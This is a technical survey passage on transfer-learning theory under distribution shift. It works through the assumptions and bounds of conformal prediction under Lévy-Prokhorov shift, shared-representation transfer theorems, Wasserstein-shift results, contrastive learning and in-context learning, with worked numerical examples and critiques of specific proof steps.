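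Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, correct the threshold and leave the predictor unchanged. They allow every example to move by up to r and a share s of the examples to move any distance. If the score has Lipschitz constant k, the corrected threshold for 90% coverage is the (90% + s) quantile of the calibration scores plus k·r. For s = 2% and k·r = 0.1, it is the 92% quantile plus 0.1. With 1,000 calibration examples, the theorem guarantees coverage of at least 89.9%. If s reaches 10%, the shift can make a tenth of the scores arbitrarily large, so only the largest possible prediction set is guaranteed to reach 90% coverage.

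The theorem also covers W1 shifts, though it is not stated in terms of W1. If examples move by W on average, at most a share W/r of them can move farther than r, so s = W/r is enough. For example, r = 0.05 and s = 0.02 cover an average move of 0.001. A larger r leaves fewer examples to treat as arbitrary but adds more to the threshold. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same two-part correction to safe planning, where the deployment environment may differ from the one the calibration data came from.

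Aolaritei and colleagues tested the correction on handwritten digits (MNIST) and ImageNet photographs, with a target coverage of 90%. They added random noise to every pixel and replaced up to 5% of the test labels with wrong ones. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the corruption grew, while the corrected sets kept their coverage. In theory, r and k follow from the noise level and the score's Lipschitz constant. But an estimate of the global constant gave a very loose threshold, so they set k = 2 by hand. Coverage held, though the theorem guarantees it only if the score's slope never exceeds 2.

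Aolaritei and colleagues also used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which the test cameras are in places absent from the training data. No one knows in advance how much of such a shift is small changes and how much is large ones, so they tried many values of r and s. The best combinations that reached 90% coverage gave sets of about 7 species out of 182. Finding those combinations required the labels of the shifted test images, and they leave estimating r and s automatically to future work.

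## Why transfer theorems assumed identical input distributions

The guarantees above cover a predictor that is left unchanged after upstream training. Transfer learning fits a new head downstream, so a low upstream loss helps only if the representation also suits the new task. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) proves a general bound for this case, and several later papers build on it. The bound assumes that the inputs of every task, upstream and downstream, follow the same distribution.

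### One representation, many heads

There are t upstream tasks, with n samples in total, and one downstream task with m samples. All tasks share a true representation h*, and task j has its own true head f_j. An example from task j has the distribution

P_j(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | f_j(h*(x))).

The labels for task j depend on j through the head, but P(x) has no index j, so the theorem assumes that all tasks have the same input distribution. The learner picks the representation ĥ and the t heads that minimise the average loss on the upstream samples. It then keeps ĥ fixed and picks the head with the lowest loss on the m downstream samples.

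To compare a representation h′ with h*, Tripuraneni and colleagues give h′ its best possible head and measure how far the expected loss still exceeds that of the true functions. The task-averaged representation difference is the mean of this excess over the upstream tasks:

D_avg(h′) = (1/t) Σ_j min_f E[ℓ(f(h′(x)), y) − ℓ(f_j(h*(x)), y)].

The worst-case representation difference is the largest excess on any new task whose true head f₀ belongs to a chosen set:

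D_max(h′) = max_{f₀} min_f E[ℓ(f(h′(x)), y) − ℓ(f₀(h*(x)), y)].

The upstream tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if D_max(h′) ≤ D_avg(h′)/ν + ε for every representation h′ the learner could pick. When ν is large and ε is small, a representation that does well on the upstream tasks must also do well on a new one.

The proof has three steps. With enough upstream samples, D_avg(ĥ) is small. Diversity turns this into a bound on D_max(ĥ). The downstream excess risk is then at most D_max(ĥ) plus the error of fitting a head to m samples. For ε = 0, and up to constants and logarithms, the result is

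downstream excess risk ≤ (1/ν) · √((C(H) + t·C(F))/n) + √(C(F)/m).

C(H) and C(F) measure the complexity of the representations and of the heads, for instance by counting parameters. The theorem also assumes that the loss is bounded, that the loss and the heads are Lipschitz, and that the true functions are among those the learner searches.

Suppose C(H) is a million, C(F) is 50, and 100 upstream tasks with ν = 1/2 supply 100 million samples in total. With 5,000 downstream samples, the bound's two terms are about 0.2 and 0.1. If the downstream task were learned alone, the bound would be √((C(H) + C(F))/m), or about 14, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. These figures show only how the bound scales, because they leave out constants, and the constant for the upstream step alone is 4,096.

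### Diverse tasks

Suppose the inputs have two independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the heads are linear with norm at most 1, and the loss is squared error. If every upstream label depends only on the first feature, a representation that drops the second has D_avg = 0, but its excess risk is 1 on a new task whose label is the second feature. If the label is the second feature in 10% of the upstream tasks and the first feature in the rest, dropping the second gives D_avg = 0.1 and D_max = 1, so ν can be at most 0.1 when ε = 0.

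For linear heads with weight vectors α_j, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that ν is at least proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the average of α_jα_jᵀ. In the example, that eigenvalue is 0.1. The slack ε allows for new heads that the upstream heads match only approximately. In another model they study, the representation is a single weighted sum of the inputs and each head is a monotone function. A new head may then lie within ε of a mixture of the upstream heads, but the guaranteed ν is only 1/t.

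### The step that uses the assumption

Upstream training controls D_avg, an average over upstream inputs. Transfer to the new task requires a small D_max, an average over downstream inputs. If all tasks share the same P(x), both averages run over the same inputs, and task diversity only has to relate the new head to the upstream heads.

The case of linear heads and squared error shows why the theorems assumed identical input distributions. Let e(x) be the residual of the best linear prediction of h*(x) from h′(x), and let Λ be the average of e(x)e(x)ᵀ over the inputs. A task with weights α has excess risk αᵀΛα. D_avg averages this quantity over the upstream weights, and D_max maximises it over new weights. If the upstream weights cover all directions, a small average forces the whole matrix Λ to be small, so every new task has a small excess risk. When the input distributions differ, D_avg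 depends on Λ_P and D_max on Λ_Q, and no condition on the weights alone can relate the two matrices.

A counterexample needs only one feature. Let upstream inputs be uniform on [0,1] and downstream inputs uniform on [1,2], and let every label be a multiple of h*(x) = x. The representation h′(x) = min(x, 1) equals h* on every upstream input, so the two have the same loss on any upstream sample, and more upstream data or tasks cannot distinguish them. But h′ outputs 1 for every downstream input. If the label is x, the best head on h′ always predicts 1.5, with a squared error of 1/12, while the best head on h* has zero error. D_avg is 0 and D_max is at least 1/12, so the diversity condition fails for every ν if ε is below 1/12.

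A new head can repair some disagreements. If h′(x) were 3x on [1,2], a weight of 1/3 would correct the predictions there. But the same head must apply to all downstream inputs. In example A with δ = 0.01, W1 is 0.01 and 99% of the downstream inputs lie in the upstream range. Let h′(x) be x up to 1 and x + 100 above it, and let the label again be x. The best weight on h′ gives a squared error of 0.326, hardly better than the 0.343 from always predicting 0. Refitting the head therefore does not remove the need for a limit on steepness.

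### Smooth representations near the upstream inputs

Suppose that h* and h′ both have Lipschitz constant L and agree on the upstream support, the set of inputs that can occur upstream. Let x be a downstream input at distance δ from its nearest point s in that set. Since h′(s) = h*(s),

‖h′(x) − h*(x)‖ ≤ ‖h′(x) − h′(s)‖ + ‖h*(s) − h*(x)‖ ≤ 2Lδ.

Equality holds when the two functions have slopes L and −L, as 1 + L(x − 1) and 1 − L(x − 1) do for x above 1. The functions x and min(x, 1) have L = 1 but differ by only δ.

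In example A, where only the strip above 1 is new, the average distance from downstream inputs to the upstream support is δ²/2, so the average disagreement is at most Lδ². For any pair of distributions, this average distance is at most W1, because every transport plan moves inputs at least that far on average. Jiao and colleagues use smoothness in this way when they require a small W1 instead of identical input distributions.

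The theorem of Tripuraneni and colleagues assumes that the loss and the heads are Lipschitz, but not that the representation is. In their neural network example, limits on the weights make the representation Lipschitz, but the proof uses those limits only to bound the complexity of the class. Upstream training also identifies a representation only up to changes that the heads can undo. For example, if ĥ equals 2h* on the upstream inputs, heads with half the weights give the same predictions, and the 2Lδ bound applies to ĥ/2 and h*.

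### A sufficient condition

Tripuraneni and colleagues assumed identical input distributions and proved that this assumption, together with their other conditions, is sufficient for transfer. Jiao and colleagues write that this earlier theorem "deemed" identical inputs "necessary", but Tripuraneni and colleagues gave no lower bound for inputs that differ, and their conclusion lists relaxing the "common design" (the common input distribution) as future work.

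The counterexample with min(x, 1) proves that a guarantee needs some restriction on the inputs or the functions, but the input distributions don't have to be identical. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2021) allows them to differ for linear representations, as long as the upstream covariance dominates the downstream one. These results first circulated in 2020, before the general theorem.

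### From random tasks to common inputs

The earliest bounds allowed each task to have its own input distribution. In 2000, Jonathan Baxter gave the first general guarantees for transfer through a shared representation. He assumed that the upstream tasks and the new task are all drawn from the same probability distribution over tasks, which he called an "environment".

In this setting, Maurer and colleagues (2016) obtained an error of order 1/√t + 1/√m, where t is the number of tasks and m is the number of samples in each. The first term doesn't shrink as m grows, so with 100 tasks it is a constant times 0.1 whether each task has a thousand samples or a million. Du and colleagues explain that we can learn the environment from t random tasks only to an accuracy of about 1/√t. Maurer and colleagues also gave an example in which this rate is unavoidable.

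Upstream data often come from a few tasks with very many samples each. Du and colleagues and Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore replaced random tasks with fixed, diverse ones and added conditions on the inputs, which let the error of the representation fall with all n upstream samples. *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves both kinds of bound for models that generate data from a condition, such as images from a text prompt. The error from learning the representation falls with the total number of samples when the tasks are diverse, but only with the number of tasks when they are random. The paper includes the random-task bound because diversity is hard to verify in practice.

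Du and colleagues make stricter assumptions about the inputs for some representations than for others. For low-dimensional linear representations, they assume only covariance dominance. For high-dimensional linear ones, they assume the same input covariance in every task, and for nonlinear ones, including two-layer neural networks, they assume the same input distribution in every task.

Linear functions need a weaker assumption because, when inputs have mean zero, their squared error depends on the input distribution only through the covariance matrix. For nonlinear functions, the rest of the distribution also matters. For example, if upstream inputs are −1 or 1 with equal probability and downstream inputs follow a standard normal distribution, both have mean 0 and variance 1. Two linear functions that agree at −1 and 1 agree everywhere, but the nonlinear features x² and |x| are equal on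 every upstream input and differ downstream, where the best multiple of |x| predicts x² with a mean squared error of about 0.45.

Du and colleagues defend the assumption of identical input distributions with an example that satisfies it. All inputs are images from ImageNet, and each task is to decide whether an image belongs to one particular class, so switching tasks changes only the labels. The assumption fails when a hospital adapts a network trained on ImageNet to tumour scans, because the images change too.

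Some later work kept the assumption for convenience. *Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features* (Zhong, Pan and Lei, 2024) studies adaptation between domains and initially gives each domain its own input distribution. Before the main theorems, it sets these distributions equal "for the simplicity of theoretical analysis", since differing inputs may require stronger assumptions on the representations. For linear representations, bounds on the moments of the inputs are enough, but in the nonlinear theorems the domains differ only in how strongly each feature predicts the label. The experiments use PACS and other image collections in which the style or setting of the pictures also changes, so these theorems do not cover them.

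Requiring identical input distributions can even rule out having different tasks. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning*, point to tasks in which a model predicts a system's next state from its current state. In the simplest version, the next state is *a* times the current state plus noise of variance 1, and each task has its own *a*. The inputs are the states, whose long-run variance is 1/(1 − *a*²), so changing the task from *a* = 0.5 to *a* = 0.9 raises the input variance from 1.33 to 5.26.

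Zhang et al. and Cheng et al. define diversity by averaging each task's loss over that task's own inputs. This definition makes sense even when the inputs differ, but ν must then account for both the input shift and the heads. In the example with min(x, 1), still no positive ν satisfies it unless ε is at least 1/12. A theorem that uses this definition does not state the assumption of identical inputs, but anyone applying it must show that ν is not too small for the shift at hand.

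### The matching assumption in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a representation without labels by making the features of similar inputs alike and those of other inputs different. In Saunshi and colleagues' 2019 model, a similar pair x and x⁺ comes from one hidden class, and a third input x⁻ comes from a class drawn at random. The loss is ℓ(h(x)·(h(x⁺) − h(x⁻))), where h(x) is the feature vector of x and ℓ is convex and decreasing, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z). The downstream task is to tell two of the classes apart, using a classifier whose weights are the mean feature vectors of the classes. The theory assumes that each class has the same input distribution in pretraining and in the downstream task.

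Let τ be the probability that two randomly drawn classes coincide. Apart from sampling error,

downstream loss ≤ (contrastive loss − τ)/(1 − τ).

Replacing h(x⁺) and h(x⁻) with their class means cannot raise the average of a convex loss. When the two classes are the same, their means cancel and the loss is 1, which is why τ appears in the numerator. With ten equally common classes and a contrastive loss of 0.37, the bound is 0.27/0.9 = 0.3.

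*Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (Alvandi and Rezaei, December 2025) allows the mean feature vector of each class to move by up to η between pretraining and the downstream task. If feature vectors have norm at most R, this changes the score h(x)·(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two class means, by at most 2Rη. If the loss function has Lipschitz constant K, the downstream loss rises by at most 2KRη. For K = R = 1 and η = 0.05, the bound in the example rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

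A bound that holds for every shift up to η has to add the largest possible increase, even though the correction for a particular shift can have either sign. The printed theorem subtracts this term instead, so a larger shift would seem to improve the guarantee.

Alvandi and Rezaei's "downstream" loss still averages over upstream inputs, so only the class means shift. W1 can bound the effect of shifting the inputs too. With the class means held fixed, the loss is Lipschitz in the feature vector, with constant at most 2KR. If the features of each class shift by at most w in W1, the change of inputs adds at most 2KRw to the loss. The class means also move by at most w, which adds at most another 2KRw.

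For a class that did not occur upstream, Alvandi and Rezaei use the distance r from its mean feature vector to the nearest mixture of upstream class means. This distance adds at most 2KRr to the bound, on top of the shift relative to that mixture. Mixtures of ten class means span at most nine dimensions, so r is positive for any new class whose mean has a component outside them.

Upstream training has no labels, so the upstream class means cannot be observed directly, though clustering the features can approximate them. Alvandi and Rezaei used the known classes of CIFAR-10 and tested a contrastively trained network on copies of the images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the class means moved. Their classifier used upstream means on downstream inputs, which is the reverse of the theorem's case of downstream means on upstream inputs.

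On PACS, the mean shift was 3.43 for photos and 7.72 for sketches. A classifier using unsupervised features and class means distinguished two classes with 79.0% accuracy on photos and 65.9% on sketches. With all seven classes, a larger shift did not always mean lower accuracy. A linear head trained on the unsupervised features reached 50.0% on cartoons and 31.3% on photos, although cartoons had the larger shift. The bound is vacuous at these distances. Two vectors of norm at most R are at most 2R apart, so 2Rη is at least η², which is about 12 for photos and 60 for sketches, while a classifier that gives every class the same score has a hinge loss of 1.

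## Transfer theorems that allow a small Wasserstein shift

Jiao and colleagues assume an upper bound on the W1 distance between the pretraining and deployment inputs, rather than assuming that the two distributions are identical. Their theorem also requires a limit on how steep the learned representation can be and an assumption that relates the features to the labels. The example with min(x, 1) illustrates why the limit on steepness is needed.

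### Shared features and sparse heads

The upstream data come from several domains, such as the art, cartoon and photo images in PACS. In domain s, the label of an input x is

y = F_s · h*(x) + noise.

All domains share the true representation h*, which turns the d coordinates of x into r features, with r much smaller than d. The head F_s is a sparse vector of r weights. Many of these weights are zero, so a domain can ignore features that matter only in other domains. For example, a colour feature may help classify photos but have zero weight for pencil sketches.

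The downstream label has an extra term:

y = F_T · h*(x) + q(Ax) + noise.

Here F_T is a new sparse head, and q(Ax) adds what the upstream features lack. The matrix A reduces the d coordinates of x to d* numbers, and q is a smooth function of those numbers. For binary labels, the probability of a positive label is the logistic function of the same sum without the noise.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform on [0,1], and the only upstream feature is x₁. If the downstream label is 2x₁, then q is zero and the learner only has to fit the head. Jiao and colleagues call this complete transfer. The label 2x₁ + x₂² gives partial transfer, with d* = 1. If the label is x₂², then F_T is zero, which they call no transfer.

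The model also requires q(Ax) to be statistically independent of h*(x) on downstream inputs, so that the two terms carry separate information. This excludes some simple interactions, such as the label x₁x₂, which fits none of the three cases because subtracting a multiple of x₁ never leaves a remainder independent of x₁.

### The upstream loss

Upstream training looks for the representation h and the heads F that minimise

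E(y − F_s·h(x))² + λ·V(h(x), s) + τ·W1(h(P), U) + μ·‖F‖₁.

The first term is the squared prediction error. The last is the sum of the absolute values of all head weights, and penalising it pushes small weights to exactly zero. The numbers λ, τ and μ set the strength of the three penalties.

V is the distance covariance between the features and the domain index s. It is defined through characteristic functions, which are the averages φ_Z(t) = E exp(i t·Z):

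V(Z, S) = ∫ |φ_{Z,S}(t, u) − φ_Z(t) φ_S(u)|² w(t, u) dt du,

where w is a fixed positive weight. The integrand compares the joint distribution with the one that independence would imply, so V is zero only if Z and S are independent. The penalty thus pushes the features towards the same distribution in every domain, even where the raw images look different. The theory assumes that h* achieves this exactly, which is demanding. If dogs were twice as common among the sketches as among the photos, a feature that identifies dogs would have a different distribution in the two domains.

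The third term is the W1 distance between the distribution of the features and U, the uniform distribution on the cube [0,1]^r. Without this term, training would have no single target, because any one-to-one transformation of h* contains the same information. Fixing the distribution of the features rules out many of these transformations, such as doubling every feature. The coordinates of U are independent, which also encourages each feature to describe a separate aspect of the input. As in a Wasserstein GAN, a second network estimates the distance, and training alternates between improving that network and improving h and the heads.

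Jiao and colleagues introduce the uniform distribution to make h* unique, but some ambiguity remains because swapping two features, or replacing a feature u with 1 − u, leaves the distribution uniform.

Uniform features also restrict the labels that linear heads can produce. Let x be uniform on [0,1] and let the average label be x². A linear head could produce this average from the feature x², but that feature is not uniform. With the uniform feature x, the head would have to be curved. Adding more independent uniform features does not help, because any weighted sum of them has a bounded density, whereas the density of x² grows without limit near 0.

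### The error of upstream training

Theorem 1 bounds how far the upstream loss of the learned pair exceeds that of the true functions. It assumes that inputs lie in [0,1]^d, that labels and weights are bounded, and that every coordinate of h* has smoothness β. With β = 1 the coordinates are Lipschitz, and with β = 2 they also have Lipschitz first derivatives. Up to constants and logarithms, the expected excess is at most

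n^(−β/(2(d+1+β))) if β ≤ 2, and n^(−β/(2d+3β)) if β > 2.

The first rate is a compromise between two errors. Let K₁ be the cap on the product of the layers' norms, which also bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. A network under this cap can approximate h* to within about K₁^(−β/(d+1)), so a larger cap helps. The sampling error is about K₁/√n, so a larger cap also hurts. The two are equal when

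K₁ = n^((d+1)/(2(d+1+β))),

and their common value is the rate in the theorem. The sampling error of the distance covariance depends on the width of the network as well, and for β > 2 this becomes the bottleneck. For very smooth functions the exponent therefore approaches 1/3 and not 1/2.

With d = 10 and β = 1, the rate is n^(−1/24), so halving the bound takes about 17 million (2²⁴) times as much upstream data. Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound has no such dependence on the input dimension because they assume that the true representation is among those the learner searches. Jiao and colleagues don't assume this, so their networks must become steeper as n grows to approximate h* more closely, and this steepness determines how much input shift the theorem allows.

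### The two assumptions about the shift

Assumption A8 limits the shift in the inputs:

W1(P, Q) ≤ ω.

The shift tolerance ω is of order n^(−1/2) for β ≤ 2 and n^(−(d+1+β)/(2d+3β)) for β > 2. P is the pooled distribution of all upstream domains, so a downstream task can violate A8 even if its inputs match one of those domains exactly. For example, suppose there are two equally common upstream domains, one with all its inputs at 0 and the other with all its inputs at 1. If all downstream inputs are at 0, then W1(P, Q) = 1/2.

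A8 is the theorem's only condition that concerns input shift alone. The new head F_T and the function q also allow the relation between inputs and labels to change, and the learner has to infer that change from the downstream sample.

Assumption A9 concerns the features. In words, if a representation has nearly the same distribution of features as h* on downstream inputs, the two must also give similar distributions of predictions among inputs that share a label. In symbols, there is a constant c such that

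E_y W1( F_T·h(X) given y, F_T·h*(X) given y ) ≤ c · W1(h(Q), h*(Q))

for every network h in the class for which the right-hand distance is small, where X follows Q. "Small" means at most of the order of the upstream error in Theorem 1.

A9 has to be an assumption because W1 between feature distributions does not depend on which input receives which feature. Suppose there is one feature, h*(X) is uniform on [0,1], and the label is h*(x). The representation 1 − h* is also uniform, so the right-hand side of A9 is zero. But on inputs with label y, h* equals y and 1 − h* equals 1 − y, and the distance between these values averages 1/2 over the labels. So no constant c satisfies A9 if the network class contains 1 − h*.

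### From the input shift to the downstream error

Lemma 9 connects the two assumptions. It bounds the extra downstream loss from using the learned representation ĥ in place of h*, while the head and q stay the same. The first step is the triangle inequality:

W1(ĥ(Q), h*(Q)) ≤ W1(ĥ(Q), ĥ(P)) + W1(ĥ(P), h*(P)) + W1(h*(P), h*(Q)).

The first term on the right is the learned representation's response to the shift. Since K₁ bounds the Lipschitz constant of ĥ, the term is at most K₁·ω, up to a constant that depends on the choice of norm. If all constants are 1, then with d = 10, β = 1 and a million upstream samples, K₁ is about 560 and ω is about 0.001. Their product is about 0.56, the same as the upstream rate n^(−1/24). Jiao and colleagues set ω so that these two errors have the same order.

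The middle term is the upstream error. It equals W1(ĥ(P), U), one of the penalties in the upstream loss, because the true features are uniform on upstream inputs. The squared error and the distance covariance of the learned pair can't be lower than those of the true functions. The weight penalty can be lower, but only by order μ, and the proof sets μ no larger than the rate in Theorem 1. The bound on the total excess therefore also bounds W1(ĥ(P), U).

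The last term measures how much the shift changes the output of the true representation h*. If β ≥ 1, h* has a fixed Lipschitz constant, and the term is at most a constant times ω. If β < 1, h* may have no Lipschitz constant, but its outputs at two inputs a distance δ apart differ by at most a constant times δ^β. The term is then of order ω^β = n^(−β/2), which is still smaller than the upstream error.

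The second step goes from features to losses. Take the downstream inputs with a given label y. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L₀ in the prediction, the dual form of W1 implies that replacing h* with ĥ changes their average loss by at most L₀ times the W1 distance between the two distributions of predictions. Averaging over y and applying A9 gives

extra downstream loss ≤ L₀ · c · W1(ĥ(Q), h*(Q)).

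These steps use only the penalty that makes the features of ĥ uniform, not the accuracy of ĥ on upstream labels. A9 alone connects the features to the downstream labels, and it plays the same role as task diversity in the theorem of Tripuraneni and colleagues.

The printed proof also has a gap when q is not zero. The predictions are F_T·ĥ(x) + q(Ax) and F_T·h*(x) + q(Ax), and the proof drops q from both as if this left the W1 distance unchanged. The step is valid if q is independent of both representations among inputs with the same label. The model's independence assumption applies only to all inputs together, and fixing the label usually breaks that independence. For example, if two independent terms add up to a label of 1, a high value of one implies a low value of the other.

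We can close the gap with the stronger assumption that the average distance between ĥ(x) and h*(x), compared input by input, is at most a constant times W1(ĥ(Q), h*(Q)). Jiao and colleagues already assume this, as A11, in their result on complete transfer. For a given input, q(Ax) has the same value in both predictions, so it cancels, and the bound on the loss follows without A9.

By the same argument, if the shift exceeds ω, the downstream error contains a term of order K₁ · W1(P, Q), as long as A9 still holds for representations that far from h*.

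### Complete, partial and no transfer

Theorem 3 adds the cost of learning from the m downstream samples. For β ≤ 2, and up to constants and logarithms,

downstream excess risk ≤ n^(−β/(2(d+1+β))) + m^(−β/(2(d*+1+2β))).

The first term comes from Lemma 9, and the second comes from fitting the head and the function q. The input dimension d does not appear in the second term because q depends on only d* numbers.

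The second exponent is weaker than it needs to be. If K is the norm cap for the network that fits q, the proof gives an error of about K/√m + K^(−β/(d*+1)). The theorem sets K to m^((d*+1)/(2(d*+1+β))), so both terms equal m^(−β/(2(d*+1+β))). The denominator should therefore contain β where the theorem has 2β. The theorem is still true, because its bound is looser than the one the proof gives. The third and latest version of the paper, from January 2025, keeps the weaker exponent. For β = 1, its abstract uses the sharper form for no transfer and the weaker one for partial transfer.

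Theorem 4 covers complete transfer, where the learner fits only F_T, using least squares with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. With high probability over the downstream sample, the distance between the fitted and true weights is at most a constant times m^(−1/2), plus a term that shrinks at the upstream rate. The proof of Theorem 3 gives the same m^(−1/2) rate for the excess risk.

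To recover the weights, and not only predict well, the downstream features must vary in every direction. Otherwise, different weights could give the same predictions. Jiao and colleagues state this as a lower bound on the norm of the feature matrix (A10), but their proof needs the bound on its smallest singular value. They also need A11, because upstream training might return the true features in a different order. A head with its weights reordered to match would then predict perfectly, but its weight vector would be far from F_T.

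The table gives the rates in m for d = 10 and β = 1. It leaves out constants, so the values show only how the bound scales.

| Case | Rate in the theorem | Rate from the proof | Value of the latter at m = 1,000 | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer, d* = 10 | m^(−1/26) | m^(−1/24) | 0.75 | 17 million times as much |
| Partial transfer, d* = 2 | m^(−1/10) | m^(−1/8) | 0.42 | 256 times as much |
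| Complete transfer | m^(−1/2) | m^(−1/2) | 0.03 | 4 times as much |

The gain from partial transfer depends on d*, the dimension of what the upstream features leave unexplained. In the earlier example with the label x₂², these features are useless but d* is 1, so the rate in m is as good as for 2x₁ + x₂². When Jiao and colleagues compare rates, they define "no transfer" as d* = d.

The upstream term limits how much this gain improves the total bound. With d = 10 and β = 1, a billion upstream samples reduce that term only to 0.42, the same as the partial-transfer term for 1,000 downstream samples. To match the complete-transfer term at m = 1,000, n would have to be m¹², or 10³⁶. For a very smooth function with β = 20, the upstream rate is n^(−1/4), and a million samples are enough. Jiao and colleagues describe the rates in m as the accuracy of the whole procedure when n is so large that the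 upstream error is negligible. In ten dimensions, this condition is realistic only if h* is very smooth or if actual training does much better than the bound.

The downstream head can also be nonlinear. If the label is a smooth function of the r features plus noise, the same proof gives a bound in which r replaces d* in the second exponent. Fitting the head on a handful of features then takes about as much downstream data as fitting an unexplained remainder of the same dimension.

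### Pretraining without labels

Upstream data often have no labels. In *Bringing Generative Learning to Representation Learning*, Jiao, Ma and colleagues (2025) also match the features to a chosen distribution, but they train the representation on unlabelled images. They then freeze the features and train a linear classifier on them to predict the downstream classes, using a labelled sample.

Their loss has two parts. The first uses augmentations, which are random changes such as cropping that should leave the meaning of an image intact. If a₁ and a₂ are two independent augmentations, the alignment loss is

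E‖f(a₁(X)) − f(a₂(X))‖²,

where f is the representation. A representation that maps every image to the same vector makes this zero, so alignment alone is not enough. The second part is λ times the W1 distance between the features of augmented images and a reference distribution. The features lie on a sphere of radius R, and the reference distribution consists of K′ tight clusters around perpendicular directions on it. A constant representation is far from this distribution and incurs a large penalty.

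Jiao, Ma and colleagues prove that when this loss is low, the class centres in the downstream data are well separated and a simple classifier has low error. They also bound the downstream classification error after training on finite samples. As in the supervised theorem, the bound has separate parts for learning the representation and fitting the classifier.

The effect of an input shift on the loss itself follows from the Lipschitz condition that they place on f. Suppose that f has Lipschitz constant L and that no augmentation increases the distance between two images by more than a factor M. The vector f(a₁(x)) − f(a₂(x)) has length at most 2R and changes by at most 2LM times the distance that x moves. Its squared length therefore has Lipschitz constant at most 8RLM. The distribution of the features moves by at most LM · W1(P, Q). Together these give

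loss on downstream inputs ≤ loss on upstream inputs + (8R + λ)·LM·W1(P, Q).

For R = L = M = λ = 1 and a shift of 0.01, the loss rises by at most 0.09. This inequality covers only input shift because neither side contains a label.

A low loss on downstream inputs is useful only if the clusters agree with the classes, and the augmentations have to ensure this. For example, a dataset might contain two pictures of cats and two of dogs, all equally common, with no augmented view of one resembling a view of another. With K′ = 2 very tight clusters, a representation can put one cat and one dog in each cluster and still have a loss near zero, but a classifier on these features can do no better than chance. With K′ = 4, each picture gets its own cluster and a linear classifier can assign any labels. The reference distribution may have more clusters than there are classes, and Jiao, Ma and colleagues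 used 384 in benchmarks with 10 or 100 classes. Each benchmark drew its pretraining and test images from the same dataset, so none tested a shift between datasets.

### Distances between distributions over tasks

In in-context learning, a language model predicts the label of a new input from k solved examples in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error when deployment tasks differ from pretraining tasks.

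They define a task as a probability distribution ρ over pairs of an input and a label. Pretraining draws T tasks from a distribution Π over tasks, with N examples of each, and deployment draws tasks from another distribution Π′. The distance between Π and Π′ is a Wasserstein distance at two levels:

𝕎(Π, Π′) = the minimum of E W1(ρ, ρ′) over all plans with ρ ~ Π and ρ′ ~ Π′.

The inner W1 measures how far the labelled examples of one task must move to match those of another. The outer minimum pairs pretraining tasks with deployment tasks so that the overall distance is as small as possible. Because examples include their labels, 𝕎 measures changes in the labelling rule as well as in the inputs.

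In a simple case, the inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the label is ax, with a slope a that varies between tasks. Moving each point (x, ax) to (x, a′x) covers a distance of |a − a′|x, which averages |a − a′|/2 over the inputs. No transport plan has a smaller average, because the two tasks' mean labels differ by the same amount. The distance between the tasks is therefore |a − a′|/2. If slopes are uniform on [0, 1] in pretraining and on [0.2, 1.2] in deployment, 𝕎 is 0.1 even though the input distribution is the same.

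The model is a function f(ρ, x) of the context and the new input, where the examples in the prompt stand in for ρ. Liu and colleagues assume that it is Lipschitz in both:

‖f(ρ, x) − f(ρ′, x′)‖ ≤ L_f · (W1(ρ, ρ′) + ‖x − x′‖).

Transformers provably satisfy this condition if the inputs are bounded, the weights are finite and the network ignores the order of the examples. L_f depends on all the layers and can grow multiplicatively with depth, like the Lipschitz bounds for ordinary networks.

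The transfer bound follows by pairing. Match each pretraining task with a deployment task, and each example of the one with an example of the other. Within a pair the loss can change because the label moves, because the new input moves, or because the context changes. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L_ℓ, these changes add up to at most C times the distance between the tasks, with

C = L_ℓ · (L_f + √2·max(1, L_f)).

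The expected loss of a fixed model therefore changes by at most C·𝕎(Π, Π′). For the model that minimises the pretraining loss, Liu and colleagues compare the result with the best model of the same class for the deployment tasks. Leaving out constants in the first three terms, they obtain

excess risk ≤ T^(−1/s) + N^(−1/D) + k^(−1/D) + 2C·𝕎(Π, Π′).

Here s measures the complexity of the distribution over tasks, and D is the combined dimension of inputs and labels. The factor 2 arises because the shift affects both the learned model and the best one. The same rates hold for models that predict from left to right, like GPT, and for models that fill in masked labels, like BERT.

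More pretraining data reduce the first two terms and more examples in the prompt reduce the third, but neither reduces the shift term. In the example with slopes, L_ℓ = L_f = 1 gives C ≈ 2.4 and a shift term of about 0.48. The examples in the prompt come from the deployment task, so a good model could infer the task's slope from them and adapt. The bound does not account for this adaptation, because it holds for every Lipschitz model, including those that ignore the prompt.

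The other terms are also loose in high dimensions. For regression with 20 inputs and one label, the third term is k^(−1/21), so halving it takes about two million times as many examples. Yet the transformers that Liu and colleagues trained on this problem came close to least squares once the prompt had more than 20 examples. If the examples of every task lie on a smooth surface of dimension above 2, that dimension replaces D in the bound.

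The theorem also applies when only the inputs shift. Suppose the inputs of every task shift by at most w in W1, while each task's labelling rule, a function with Lipschitz constant G plus noise independent of the input, stays fixed. If we pair the inputs by an optimal plan and give both members of a pair the same noise, the distance between their labelled examples is at most √(1+G²) times the distance between the inputs. Therefore 𝕎 is at most √(1+G²)·w. With G = L_ℓ = L_f = 1 and w = 0.01, the shift term is about 0.07.

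This term stays the same however much data pretraining uses, because L_f is fixed. In the supervised theorem, the corresponding factor K₁ grows with n, so the tolerated shift must shrink. The factors behave differently because Jiao and colleagues compare the learned model with the true functions, which their networks can approximate closely only by becoming steeper, while Liu and colleagues compare it with the best model in a class of fixed steepness. Their bound excludes the error that even this best model makes.

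## How small the shift must be and whether samples can show it

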